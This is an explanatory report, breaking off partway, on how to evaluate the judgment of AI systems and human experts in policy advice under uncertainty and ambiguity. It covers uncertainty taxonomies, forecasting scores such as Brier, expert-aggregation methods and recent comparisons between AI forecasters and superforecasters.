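# Measuring AI judgment in policy advice under ambiguity and missing information

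## Why some policy advice has no answer key

Policy advice helps people with public authority, such as ministers, mayors and regulators, decide what to do. An adviser finds out what the decision-maker wants to achieve, gathers evidence, works out what each option would probably lead to, and usually recommends one. Civil servants, scientific committees and consultants have long done this work. Officials now also ask AI chatbots policy questions. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text and write their own answers.

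Some policy questions have answers that can be checked. If a finance minister asks what a 1 percent rise in the state pension would cost, an official can take 1 percent of the pension bill, allow for deaths and new claims, and later compare the estimate with the next year's accounts. An examiner could write an answer key for that question, but not for whether the minister should raise the pension at all. The accounts can't show whether the rise was right, because that depends on what else the money could have bought and how much pensioners' comfort matters compared with, say, shorter hospital queues.

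A claim about what matters, or how much, is a value judgment, which evidence can inform but not decide. *From epistemology to policy*, an article on philosophy courses for science students, illustrates this with an idealized adviser who serves one clear goal and knows exactly what each option would lead to. In recommending mandatory vaccination, even that adviser still accepts a moral claim, that the state may suspend a person's right to refuse a medical intervention.

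Real advisers work with missing information, meaning that they lack some of the facts that bear on the decision. What a sensible adviser should do about a gap depends on the kind of gap it is.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Andy Stirling's *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) offers a widely used classification of these gaps. It distinguishes four conditions by how much people trust their knowledge of the probabilities and how much they trust their knowledge of the possible outcomes.

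Risk is the condition in which people trust their estimates of both the probabilities and the outcomes. A country with steady traffic and decades of accident records can estimate how many people will die on its roads next year. Officials can multiply the probability of each kind of accident by the harm it does, add up the results, and compare the expected totals for two speed limits. Even here, Stirling points out, somebody has to choose which options to compare and how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

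Under uncertainty in the strict sense, people can list the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for assigning them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight reserved the word for this condition in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) because he held that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". Pandemics are an example. An essay in the magazine *Prospect* classes them as "radical uncertainty" even though people have imagined them many times. Stirling recommends ranges, scenarios and sensitivity tests for such cases (a sensitivity test reworks a calculation under different assumptions to see whether the advice changes).

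Ambiguity arises when people disagree about what the outcomes are, or about which outcomes are good or bad. Stirling's example is the dispute over genetically modified crops. Much of it concerns what counts as harm, rather than how likely an agreed harm is. Some people mean damage to human health, others the loss of small farmers' livelihoods, and others corporate control of seeds. This kind of ambiguity persists even after the effects are known. After twenty harvests with every effect on record, a ministry that judges the crop by tonnes produced and a farmer who is no longer allowed to save seed could still disagree about whether it did harm.

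Ignorance means that nobody has listed the outcome as a possibility. Stirling's earlier article *Keep it complex* (2010) gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and benign until people belatedly recognized that they were interfering with the ozone layer. Early on, no formal assessment treated that harm as a possible risk, and the warnings came from dissenters. Scoones and Stirling (2020) note in *The Politics of Uncertainty* that surprises can also be pleasant. An adviser cannot describe these outcomes in advance but can leave room for them, for instance by preferring steps that a government can reverse.

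These labels describe people's knowledge, and Stirling states that two people can regard the same knowledge differently. People can also easily mistake uncertainty for risk. Stirling gathered 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative comparison. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Two advisers who had read different studies could therefore write opposite recommendations, both confident and well sourced, so good sourcing does not establish good judgment.

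Many policy choices involve several of these conditions at once. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organization RAND, uses a similar definition. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds that governments often decide repeatedly, and each decision changes the system that the next one must address.

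### The other meaning of "ambiguity"

Decision theorists use "ambiguity" in a different sense, which goes back to an argument about whether Knight's uncertainty exists. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage held that a person's bets reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if a coin lands heads must think rain is more likely than heads. If the person's choices follow a few consistency rules, an observer can work out the probability they assign to any event, so all uncertainty becomes risk.

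Daniel Ellsberg replied in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with an example of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they prefer the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. Let *p* be their probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red implies that *p* is less than 0.5, while preferring it for black implies that 1 − *p* is less than 0.5 and so *p* is more than 0.5, which is a contradiction. Ellsberg reported informal answers rather than a controlled experiment, but a number of reasonable people, including Savage, stood by their choices after hearing this objection.

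Ellsberg proposed that these people were responding to the quality of their information about the odds, meaning its amount, reliability and agreement. He called a lack of that quality "ambiguity", and economists still use the word that way. On Stirling's map, this is uncertainty, because counting the balls would resolve it. Stirling's ambiguity covers disputes that no count could settle, such as what "harm" means. This report uses the word in a sense closer to Stirling's. A question, term or aim is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading, so that more data alone would not settle it.

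An evaluator who sides with Savage can ask an adviser for the probability of any well-defined event, however thin the evidence, and score the answer once the outcome is known. Stirling does not deny that people can produce such probabilities, but argues that no single one is objectively correct beforehand. If the terms describing the event are in dispute, however, the evaluator cannot score a probability until somebody chooses what those terms mean.

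### Problems without a final test

Waiting has another limit. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that planners, unlike chess players and mathematicians, cannot tell when they have solved a problem. A policy's effects continue for years, nobody can trace them through everyone they affect, and a late effect may outweigh all the early ones. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works, then remove it and try the alternative on neighbourhoods in their original state. Rittel and Webber also concluded that, because a plural society has no undisputed public good, policies that respond to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false".

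Even when policy advice has no answer key, some plans are better than others, so measuring the advice is still worthwhile. A motorway plan that ignores the families living on the route is worse than the same plan with those families considered, whatever one thinks of motorways. Evaluators can often rank two pieces of advice without knowing the right decision, by looking at how the adviser reached the recommendation and what the adviser told the decision-maker.

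Judgment, in this sense, is reaching and explaining a defensible recommendation when the evidence and the rules do not fix one answer. It has three parts:

- **Recognizing unknowns** is noticing which decisive facts are missing and which terms have several readings.
- **Weighing scenarios** is working out how each option would fare if the unknown facts turned out one way or another, and choosing in the light of that.
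- **Flagging value judgments** is showing the decision-maker where the recommendation rests on a view about what matters, a duty that stands even if, as some philosophers hold, no adviser can keep values out altogether.

The word "recommendation" in that definition is open to challenge. Stirling wants advisers to give "plural and conditional" advice, which lays out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. Stirling's example is the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, whose reports detail members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons. Officials may find such advice unhelpful. When Stirling and colleagues mapped the views of leading British science advisers on genetically modified crops this way, civil servants said the results would be "absolutely no use" in practice, although the cabinet minister concerned, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. That is a single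 anecdote from an interested party. Still, a minister has to act, and an adviser can recommend one course while making plain which assumptions would favour another.

### An invented case: closing the schools

A new respiratory virus is spreading, and cases double every five days. A minister asks an adviser, "Should I close schools for four weeks to protect children?" Nobody knows how much children transmit the virus. "Protect children" may mean protecting them from infection or from lost schooling. The minister also has to weigh older people's lives, which closure might save, against children's education.

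Part of this can be calculated. If nothing changes, cases multiply by 2 to the power of 28/5 over the four weeks, or about 48. The effect of closing schools depends on the missing fact, which is how much children transmit. Suppose they transmit a great deal and closure stretches the doubling time from five days to ten. Cases then multiply by about 7, the level they would otherwise have reached in two weeks, so closure delays the epidemic by two weeks. If children hardly transmit at all, cases still multiply by 48 and pupils lose a month of school. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, since cases grow about 2.6-fold in every week of delay.

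A good answer would have to contain at least the following:

- It covers both readings of "protect children", or the adviser asks the minister which one is meant.
- It names transmission by children as the fact on which the choice turns, with a way to find out (tracing who infected whom in a sample of households, for instance) and the cost of waiting for the result.
- It compares closure, open schools and something in between, such as a two-week closure with a review, under both high and low transmission.
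- It tells the minister that weighing older people's lives against children's education is a value judgment, and how the advice would change with a different weighting.
- It recommends something, and states which new finding would reverse the recommendation.

Two advisers could meet all these demands and still disagree, without either making a mistake that an examiner could mark. One might recommend closing the schools for two weeks because the growth is so fast and a closure is easy to end. The other might recommend keeping them open because the loss to pupils is certain and the benefit is not.

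Suppose a third adviser opens a page of advice with the doubling time, notes that schools bring many households into contact, and recommends a four-week closure with online lessons, free meals for poorer pupils and a clear message to parents. The page reads well and each sentence may be true. But the minister would not realise from it that there was anything to decide, because the adviser has assumed that children spread the virus, taken "protect" to mean "protect from infection", and not mentioned that pupils would be made worse off for the sake of older people.

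Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, describe a similar failure. A student uses generative AI to assess a vaccination strategy and hands in a clear, logical analysis that draws on evidence from around the world. But it overlooks the area's unreliable vaccine refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust, which would almost certainly make the strategy fail. Turekian and colleagues argue that AI increasingly excels at information and analysis, while expertise and judgment remain with humans. They base this on long experience in diplomacy, universities and technology, and report no test of it.

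### Why exam scores miss judgment

The usual way to test a language model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. In exam-style benchmarks, a program scores each model by comparing its answers with an answer key. To ensure that each question has only one correct answer, the examiner has to supply every fact needed, define the terms and exclude conflicts of value. This removes the missing information, ambiguity and value conflicts that call for judgment. "Cases double every five days; by what factor do they grow in 28 days?" is a fair exam question. But the examiner can write a key for "Should the minister close the schools, yes or no?" only by taking a side, and careless advice would then earn the same mark as careful advice whenever both said "close".

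The format also allows only one reply, whereas an adviser can ask what the minister means. *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy* argues for this kind of exchange, in which scientists keep talking with policymakers instead of just delivering results.

Showing that a model lacks political judgment requires a standard that does not depend on whether the reader likes its conclusion. In February 2025, just after OpenAI's o3 had set records on several benchmarks, Turobov (2025) warned in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* that policymakers might mistake such scores for political competence. Turobov gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another strong model of the time, the proposed rules of the British compensation scheme for people infected through contaminated blood, along with criticism of them, and asked it to judge the rules as a member of a high-level political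 committee. The model advised against adopting them and recommended a revision with timelines, a budget and an impact assessment. Turobov found this outside the realm of sensible political decision-making. It may have been, but this is one reader's opinion of one answer from a model now long out of date, and another reader might think a missing budget a respectable reason to send regulations back.

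A test based on any such standard must be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. A valid test of judgment has to keep the gaps and conflicts in its questions, and its scores must rise with better judgment and not with length, polish or caution. Caution is the hardest of these to keep from affecting scores. If graders give a point for every mention of uncertainty, an adviser who hedges every answer, including the pension sum, will score best. So the test also needs questions in which nothing is missing and the right response is a plain answer.

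Reliability is whether repeated or independent measurements agree. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a single reply is only a sample of its advice. Graders also vary, and on policy questions their own values can affect their scores. A grader who would keep the schools open may mark down a sound case for closing them. Agreement among graders is not enough, because they could agree perfectly on something that has little to do with judgment, such as the number of words in each answer.

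No single method meets both requirements for all three parts of judgment. Researchers have instead gathered several kinds of evidence, and they can use each kind to answer a narrower question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | In the school-closure case |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against later events | Do the adviser's probabilities match what happens? | Did hospital admissions pass the forecast level by the stated date? |
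| Trials of structured analytic techniques (written procedures for setting out hypotheses, assumptions and evidence step by step) | Does following the procedure improve the reasoning? | Does an adviser who must list assumptions notice the one about children? |
| Tests with planted gaps | Does the adviser notice what is missing, and answer plainly when nothing is? | Does the advice change once the transmission rate is in the question? |
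| Scenario exercises and simulated crises | Does the advice hold up across different futures, and stay consistent when the facts are the same? | Would a two-week closure be tolerable under both high and low transmission? |
| Experiments on hidden value judgments | Does the recommendation rest on a weighting that the adviser has not disclosed? | How many weeks of schooling does the adviser implicitly trade for one life? |
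| Grading by experts or by AI | Do informed readers find the whole answer well reasoned, and do they agree? | Would an epidemiologist and a head teacher give it similar marks? |
| Studies of officials who use the advice | Do people decide better with it than without it? | Does the minister see the choice more clearly after reading it? |

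## Scoring judgment against later events, in experts and in AI

Forecasts are the part of policy advice that researchers can check against later events. If an adviser tells a minister that weekly hospital admissions will probably pass 2,000 by the end of the month, anyone can look up the figure afterwards. Researchers have scored human experts this way since the 1980s, and most tests of AI forecasters use the same methods.

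### Tetlock's experts

According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began his work because highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. To find out, he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts over 20 years. *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019) reports that the experts averaged more than 12 years in their specialties. They came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*.

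Most questions had three possible outcomes. *Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10. A person who knows nothing can give each outcome a one-third probability, which provides a baseline.

Many experts barely beat that baseline. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts did better than non-experts but worse than simple algorithms, such as a rule that the recent trend will continue. That is a more careful lesson than the common summary that the study proves experts are terrible forecasters.

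Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas and qualified their claims forecast better than those who explained everything by one big theory. Experts whom journalists often consulted did slightly worse than obscure ones. Anyone who grades advice by how it reads could therefore favor worse forecasters, because a bold single explanation is engaging to read.

### What a Brier score measures

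Forecasting researchers usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so figures from different tournaments may not be comparable.)

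*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Brier score can distinguish forecasters whom a simpler count of right and wrong answers would rate equally. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6, and one forecaster says 0.6 while another says 1. Both think the event more likely than not, so both are counted as right 60 percent of the time. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40, where lower is better, so the overconfident forecaster scores worse. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

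In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

An evaluator first groups all the forecasts that gave the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that occurred. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it is high when the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events occur, so the forecaster cannot change it.

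Suppose two advisers forecast whether hospitals will overflow in each of 100 districts, and 50 districts do overflow. The first adviser says 0.5 for every district, which gives no calibration error but also no resolution, and scores 0.25. The second says 0.9 for 50 districts, of which 40 overflow, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 10 overflow. The second adviser is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.1² = 0.01, but has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, so the score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Only the second adviser's forecasts would help a minister decide which districts should get a limited number of spare beds.

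### Why one result says little

Now suppose the minister asks about a single event, whether admissions will pass 2,000 by the end of the month, and the true chance is 0.7. One adviser says 0.9 and another says 0.6. The second is closer to the truth and has the better expected score:

| Adviser's forecast | Score if it happens (chance 0.7) | Score if it does not (chance 0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
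| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

But the event happens 70 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the adviser who said 0.9 scores better. A minister who chose between the advisers by their scores on the first forecast would therefore usually keep the worse one.

Scoring more questions makes the worse adviser less likely to come out ahead, but the chance falls slowly. If the two advisers repeated their answers on 50 independent questions of this kind, the worse one would still be ahead about 22 percent of the time, and on 100 questions about 11 percent. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a similar estimate, in which a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise beats a perfect one in 24 percent of 50-question tournaments. Few advisers give a minister 50 forecasts that can be scored.

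People judge decisions from single results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions made under uncertainty, along with the results. In one case, a surgeon decided to operate on a man with heart trouble, knowing the death rate for the operation. The students had all the information the surgeon had, but they rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived than when he died. Students whom the researchers asked said the outcome should not affect their ratings, but it did.

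A policy decision is even harder to judge by its result, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have done, as with Rittel and Webber's motorway. If hospital admissions stay low after the minister closes the schools, the closure may have worked, or the epidemic may have faded for other reasons.

### Making groups forecast better

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran tournaments in which academic teams forecast elections, conflicts, treaties and similar events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, puts its lead over the official control group at 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock attributed the result to picking the right people, letting them interact, training them,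 and using an "extremizing" algorithm.

The evidence for training and teamwork is strong because the researchers assigned volunteers to them at random. Training lasted about an hour and covered habits such as starting from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before) and averaging several estimates. It improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years. Teams that shared information and questioned each other's reasons beat people working alone by about 23 percent in the first year. The project also took the top 2 percent of forecasters each year, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. Their performance then improved further. But they had been chosen for their scores, worked with able colleagues and had a title to live up to, and no one can say how much each of these contributed.

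Extremizing pushes an average forecast away from 0.5. Suppose several forecasters each say 0.7, but each knows something that the others don't. If they pooled what they knew, they would be more confident. One common formula squares the odds, which turns 0.7 into about 0.84. But if the forecasters all have the same information, the formula only makes the average overconfident.

Roger Cooke's classical model combines experts' estimates, giving some experts more weight than others. Engineers and volcanologists use it to estimate quantities for which they have little data. The analyst first asks each expert questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not, such as how many pupils in a certain region were off sick in one week of a past flu season. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value,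 and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If the expert judges their uncertainty accurately, the truth should fall outside the range from low to high about twice in 20 questions.

Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert with accurate uncertainty would get results at least as far from the expected pattern as this expert's. The score is 1 if the true values fall outside the expert's ranges on two of 20 questions, once on each side, and the rest split evenly around the expert's middle values. With the same even split, it falls to about 0.62 for four misses and 0.006 for eight. The analyst multiplies this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts cannot score well just by giving very wide ones. Experts below a calibration threshold get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to the product of their two scores.

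Critics such as Robert Clemen objected that early support for the model came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke answered in 2017 by setting the weights on some questions and testing them on others. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Anyone using the method still has to assume that people who are good at the test questions are also good at the policy question, whose answer nobody knows yet.

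The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives discussion a larger role. Each participant first researches the question and privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion of the reasons behind them and of what the question means. Participants then revise their answers, again in private so that a senior colleague doesn't set the number for everyone, and the facilitator averages the revised answers.

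Victoria Hemming and colleagues scored judgment against later events in 2018, when they asked 76 participants in eight groups to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled answers almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both, partly because it exposed different readings of the same question. The effect of discussion may be the more interesting result for policy advice, because a panel on school closures that never discussed what "protect children" meant could end up averaging its members' answers to two different questions.

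### AI against the best human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. The longest-running comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute operates. Its "market" questions come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates its "dataset" questions from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. The leaderboard converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

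Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected parity in November. In July 2026, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy it could not statistically distinguish from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system, which uses several language models to write sub-questions, search the news and combine forecasts, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

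According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, the superforecasters still topped the overall table that month with 69.3 points, and a model from the company came fourth with 67.7. "Indistinguishable" therefore does not mean that AI had moved ahead. The institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that chance alone would often produce a gap this size between two equally good forecasters. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real human lead remained possible.

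To compare superforecasters with AI, the institute uses human predictions last collected in 2024 and adjusts both sides' scores for the difficulty of their questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human predictions stay fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the institute also says that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters' published scores have also differed. In spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put their market score at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. In August an independent analysis, *The copier line*, calculated a superforecaster score of about 0.060. Nobody had asked the superforecasters for new predictions, so later resolutions or changes in the scoring must account for the difference.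 The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports two further objections from superforecasters the company surveyed. They said many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. They also said that with several systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

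A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI entrants by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still beat every individual AI system. Pooling all 274 AI entrants gave a much worse result than pooling the top ten, so choosing forecasters by performance helped here too. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament in August.

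On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants can see the current market price, which reflects the opinions of many traders, so a system that only copied the price would score well. *The copier line* found no entrant that had beaten the price it was given, after correcting for 527 statistical tests. An official who reads a high score as a sign of independent insight may therefore be crediting the AI with the traders' judgment.

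### Grading the reasoning separately

Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena partly to distinguish between forecasters who give the same probability for very different reasons. It takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news and market prices. Each model returns a probability and a short explanation, and the researchers grade the two separately.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184 on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, effectively tying the market's 0.187. It was better calibrated than the market, but a simple strategy of betting on its forecasts would have returned about 94 cents for every dollar bet.

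The researchers had a language model grade the explanations for a sample of 100 events, with marks from 1 to 5 for the choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis, fit between reasoning and probability, and recognition of uncertainty. GPT-5 came first with an average of 3.88. The other models ranked differently on explanations than on forecasting accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a better Brier score than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.194 against 0.197, and the lowest calibration error of the five models that the paper highlights, but its explanations averaged 3.41, below Gemini's 3.57.

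So a good forecasting record does not guarantee a good explanation, or vice versa. The size of the difference is less certain, because when people graded 170 of the forecasts with the same criteria, their marks differed from the AI judge's by up to about half a point on average. On recognition of uncertainty, the criterion closest to an adviser noticing what it doesn't know, all the models except Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored within 0.3 points of one another. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may rank differently.

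### Forecasting a war as it unfolded

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on questions a foreign minister would ask in the first days of a war, which prediction markets rarely cover. The questions concerned the conflict that began in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each one, they gave the models only news published before it, between 158 and 1,787 articles, and asked three to five questions with checkable answers. They later extracted the probabilities by hand from all 42 sets of answers.

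On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models disagreed about what the American military build-up meant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that a deployment of that size had created its own momentum and gave diplomacy a low chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash put more weight on reports of progress in talks and read the build-up mainly as leverage. The strikes made Claude's judgment look better than theirs, but on 3 March, when asked whether more countries would join in and start ground operations, Claude had the lowest score of any model on any date.

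The models scored an average of 0.79 on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise. They averaged 0.67 on questions about the war spreading to other countries, and the same on questions about political signals and leadership. Li and colleagues suggest that models follow chains of economic cause and effect more reliably than they interpret ambiguous intentions. The results fit that explanation, but the economic questions may also have been easier. There were only nine of them, and the study had no human forecasters for comparison.

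The scores also need caution because Li and colleagues subtracted the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome from 1, which is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.58, while an overconfident forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate scores, and they treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' arguments.

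Some of the questions were also ambiguous. One asked whether attacks on shipping could lead to "significant volatility" in oil prices, without giving a figure. Another asked whether the overall intensity of the conflict could begin to decrease. To score such answers, the researchers had to decide what had "occurred" by their cut-off date, at least a week later, and they say a different cut-off could change some of the labels.

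### Ranking business ventures before the result

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested a kind of judgment closer to choosing among options. They took 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise the most. They registered all the predictions in early November 2025, before the campaigns ended. An AI model had condensed each campaign into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, so that everyone judged the same information. Each language model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons.

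The researchers then compared each predicted ranking with the real one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. Three investors with business-school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19.

The lead over the managers is clear, though each manager judged only three pairs, so each comparison received little more than one opinion on average. The lead over the best investor is less certain, with a p-value of 0.063 from 30 projects. In a second sample of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, accuracy fell somewhat, but many of the same models did well.

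The result also depends on the measure of success. The managers' top five picks had raised 85 percent of the possible total, compared with only 50 percent for the investor with the best overall ranking, because the managers spotted the few projects that raised the most money. A fund that can back five projects should care about the total its top five raise. A minister ranking flood defences might care more about avoiding the worst choice, which neither that total nor overall ranking accuracy measures.

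Csaszar and colleagues limit their claim to evaluating standard information about outcomes that an outside market decides. Their forecasters did not have to invent an option, carry it out, or allow for rivals' reactions. An adviser on school closures has to do all three, including allowing for parents who may arrange their own childcare or ignore the rules.

### From forecasts to advice

A forecasting score covers only the factual part of advice. The two advisers who disagreed about closing the schools could state the same probabilities and earn the same score but still differ in their value judgments.

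Even the factual part is hard to score. A minister needs to know what would happen under each option, which requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely hospitals are to overflow if schools close. If the schools stay open, that forecast can't be scored. And if no government has tried the policy, there may be no similar cases from which to build a track record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement, and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

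Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead policymakers about a policy's effect. Suppose 50 districts have severe outbreaks and 50 have mild ones, and officials close schools in 40 of the severe districts and 10 of the mild ones. Closure lowers the chance that hospitals overflow from 80 to 60 percent in severe districts, and from 20 to 10 percent in mild ones. Overall, hospitals overflow in 50 percent of the districts that close schools and 32 percent of those that don't. A forecaster who gave those two figures would be right, but a minister who took them as the effect of closure would wrongly conclude that closing schools makes overflow more likely, although it lowers the chance in both groups of districts.

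One remedy, which Alexander describes, is to ask for many narrower forecasts that hold other facts fixed, such as the severity of the outbreak. Making so many forecasts would exhaust people, but an AI system could do it easily. The remedy works only if the forecaster includes the facts that matter. The institute is therefore testing it in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what changes as a result. In a real epidemic, which can't be replayed, governments could choose at random which districts close first, then compare the forecasts for both groups with what happened.

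AI systems may already know how past decisions turned out. An evaluator who asks a 2026 model whether Britain should have closed its schools in March 2020 is testing its memory as well as its judgment. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that several papers claiming that AI beats superforecasters relied on questions that had already resolved. Telling a model to forget the outcomes does not solve this. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which models asked to pretend they did not know outcomes did not behave as if they were really ignorant. Live questions avoid the problem, but evaluators have to wait for the answers.

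Scoring against later events favours questions that resolve soon and clearly. In Prophet Arena, 76 percent of the events were about sport and 7 percent about politics. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after reweighting the categories, but reweighting cannot add the kinds of question that no market offers. A pension reform may take forty years to show its effects, and by then the model that recommended it will no longer be in use. A good forecasting record may also not carry over to fields that change quickly. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and that AI solved one within months. One such error proves little, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

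Short-run questions can test some of an adviser's judgment sooner. Tetlock has proposed breaking a big question into clusters of small ones whose answers would shift the odds on the big one. For the schools, an evaluator might ask each adviser whether a household survey due in two weeks will find that children often infect their parents. Suppose an adviser starts with even odds that children transmit a great deal, and expects such a finding with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.3 if they don't. If the survey reports that finding, the adviser should raise the probability that children transmit a great deal to about 0.73. The evaluator can score the prediction about the survey and check whether the adviser made that revision. Evaluators can also check logical consistency immediately, such as whether an adviser's probabilities add up to 1.

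These proxies depend on the adviser's unscored judgment of how strongly the small question bears on the large one. The figures 0.8 and 0.3 are themselves estimates. An evaluator could check them over many epidemics, but for a policy that a country adopts once in a generation, the evaluator can only ask why the adviser chose them.

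## Trials of structured analytic techniques, in analysts and in AI

Intelligence agencies often have to act on an analyst's conclusion long before they learn whether it was right, and sometimes they never learn. They have therefore tried to improve analysts' reasoning with written procedures called structured analytic techniques. Researchers have tested these techniques on human analysts and, more recently, on AI models.

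### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer was a CIA operations officer for 24 years before becoming a specialist in analytic methods there in 1975, according to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*. He read about psychologists' experiments on how people handle incomplete information, wrote articles about them for colleagues, and later collected these articles in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

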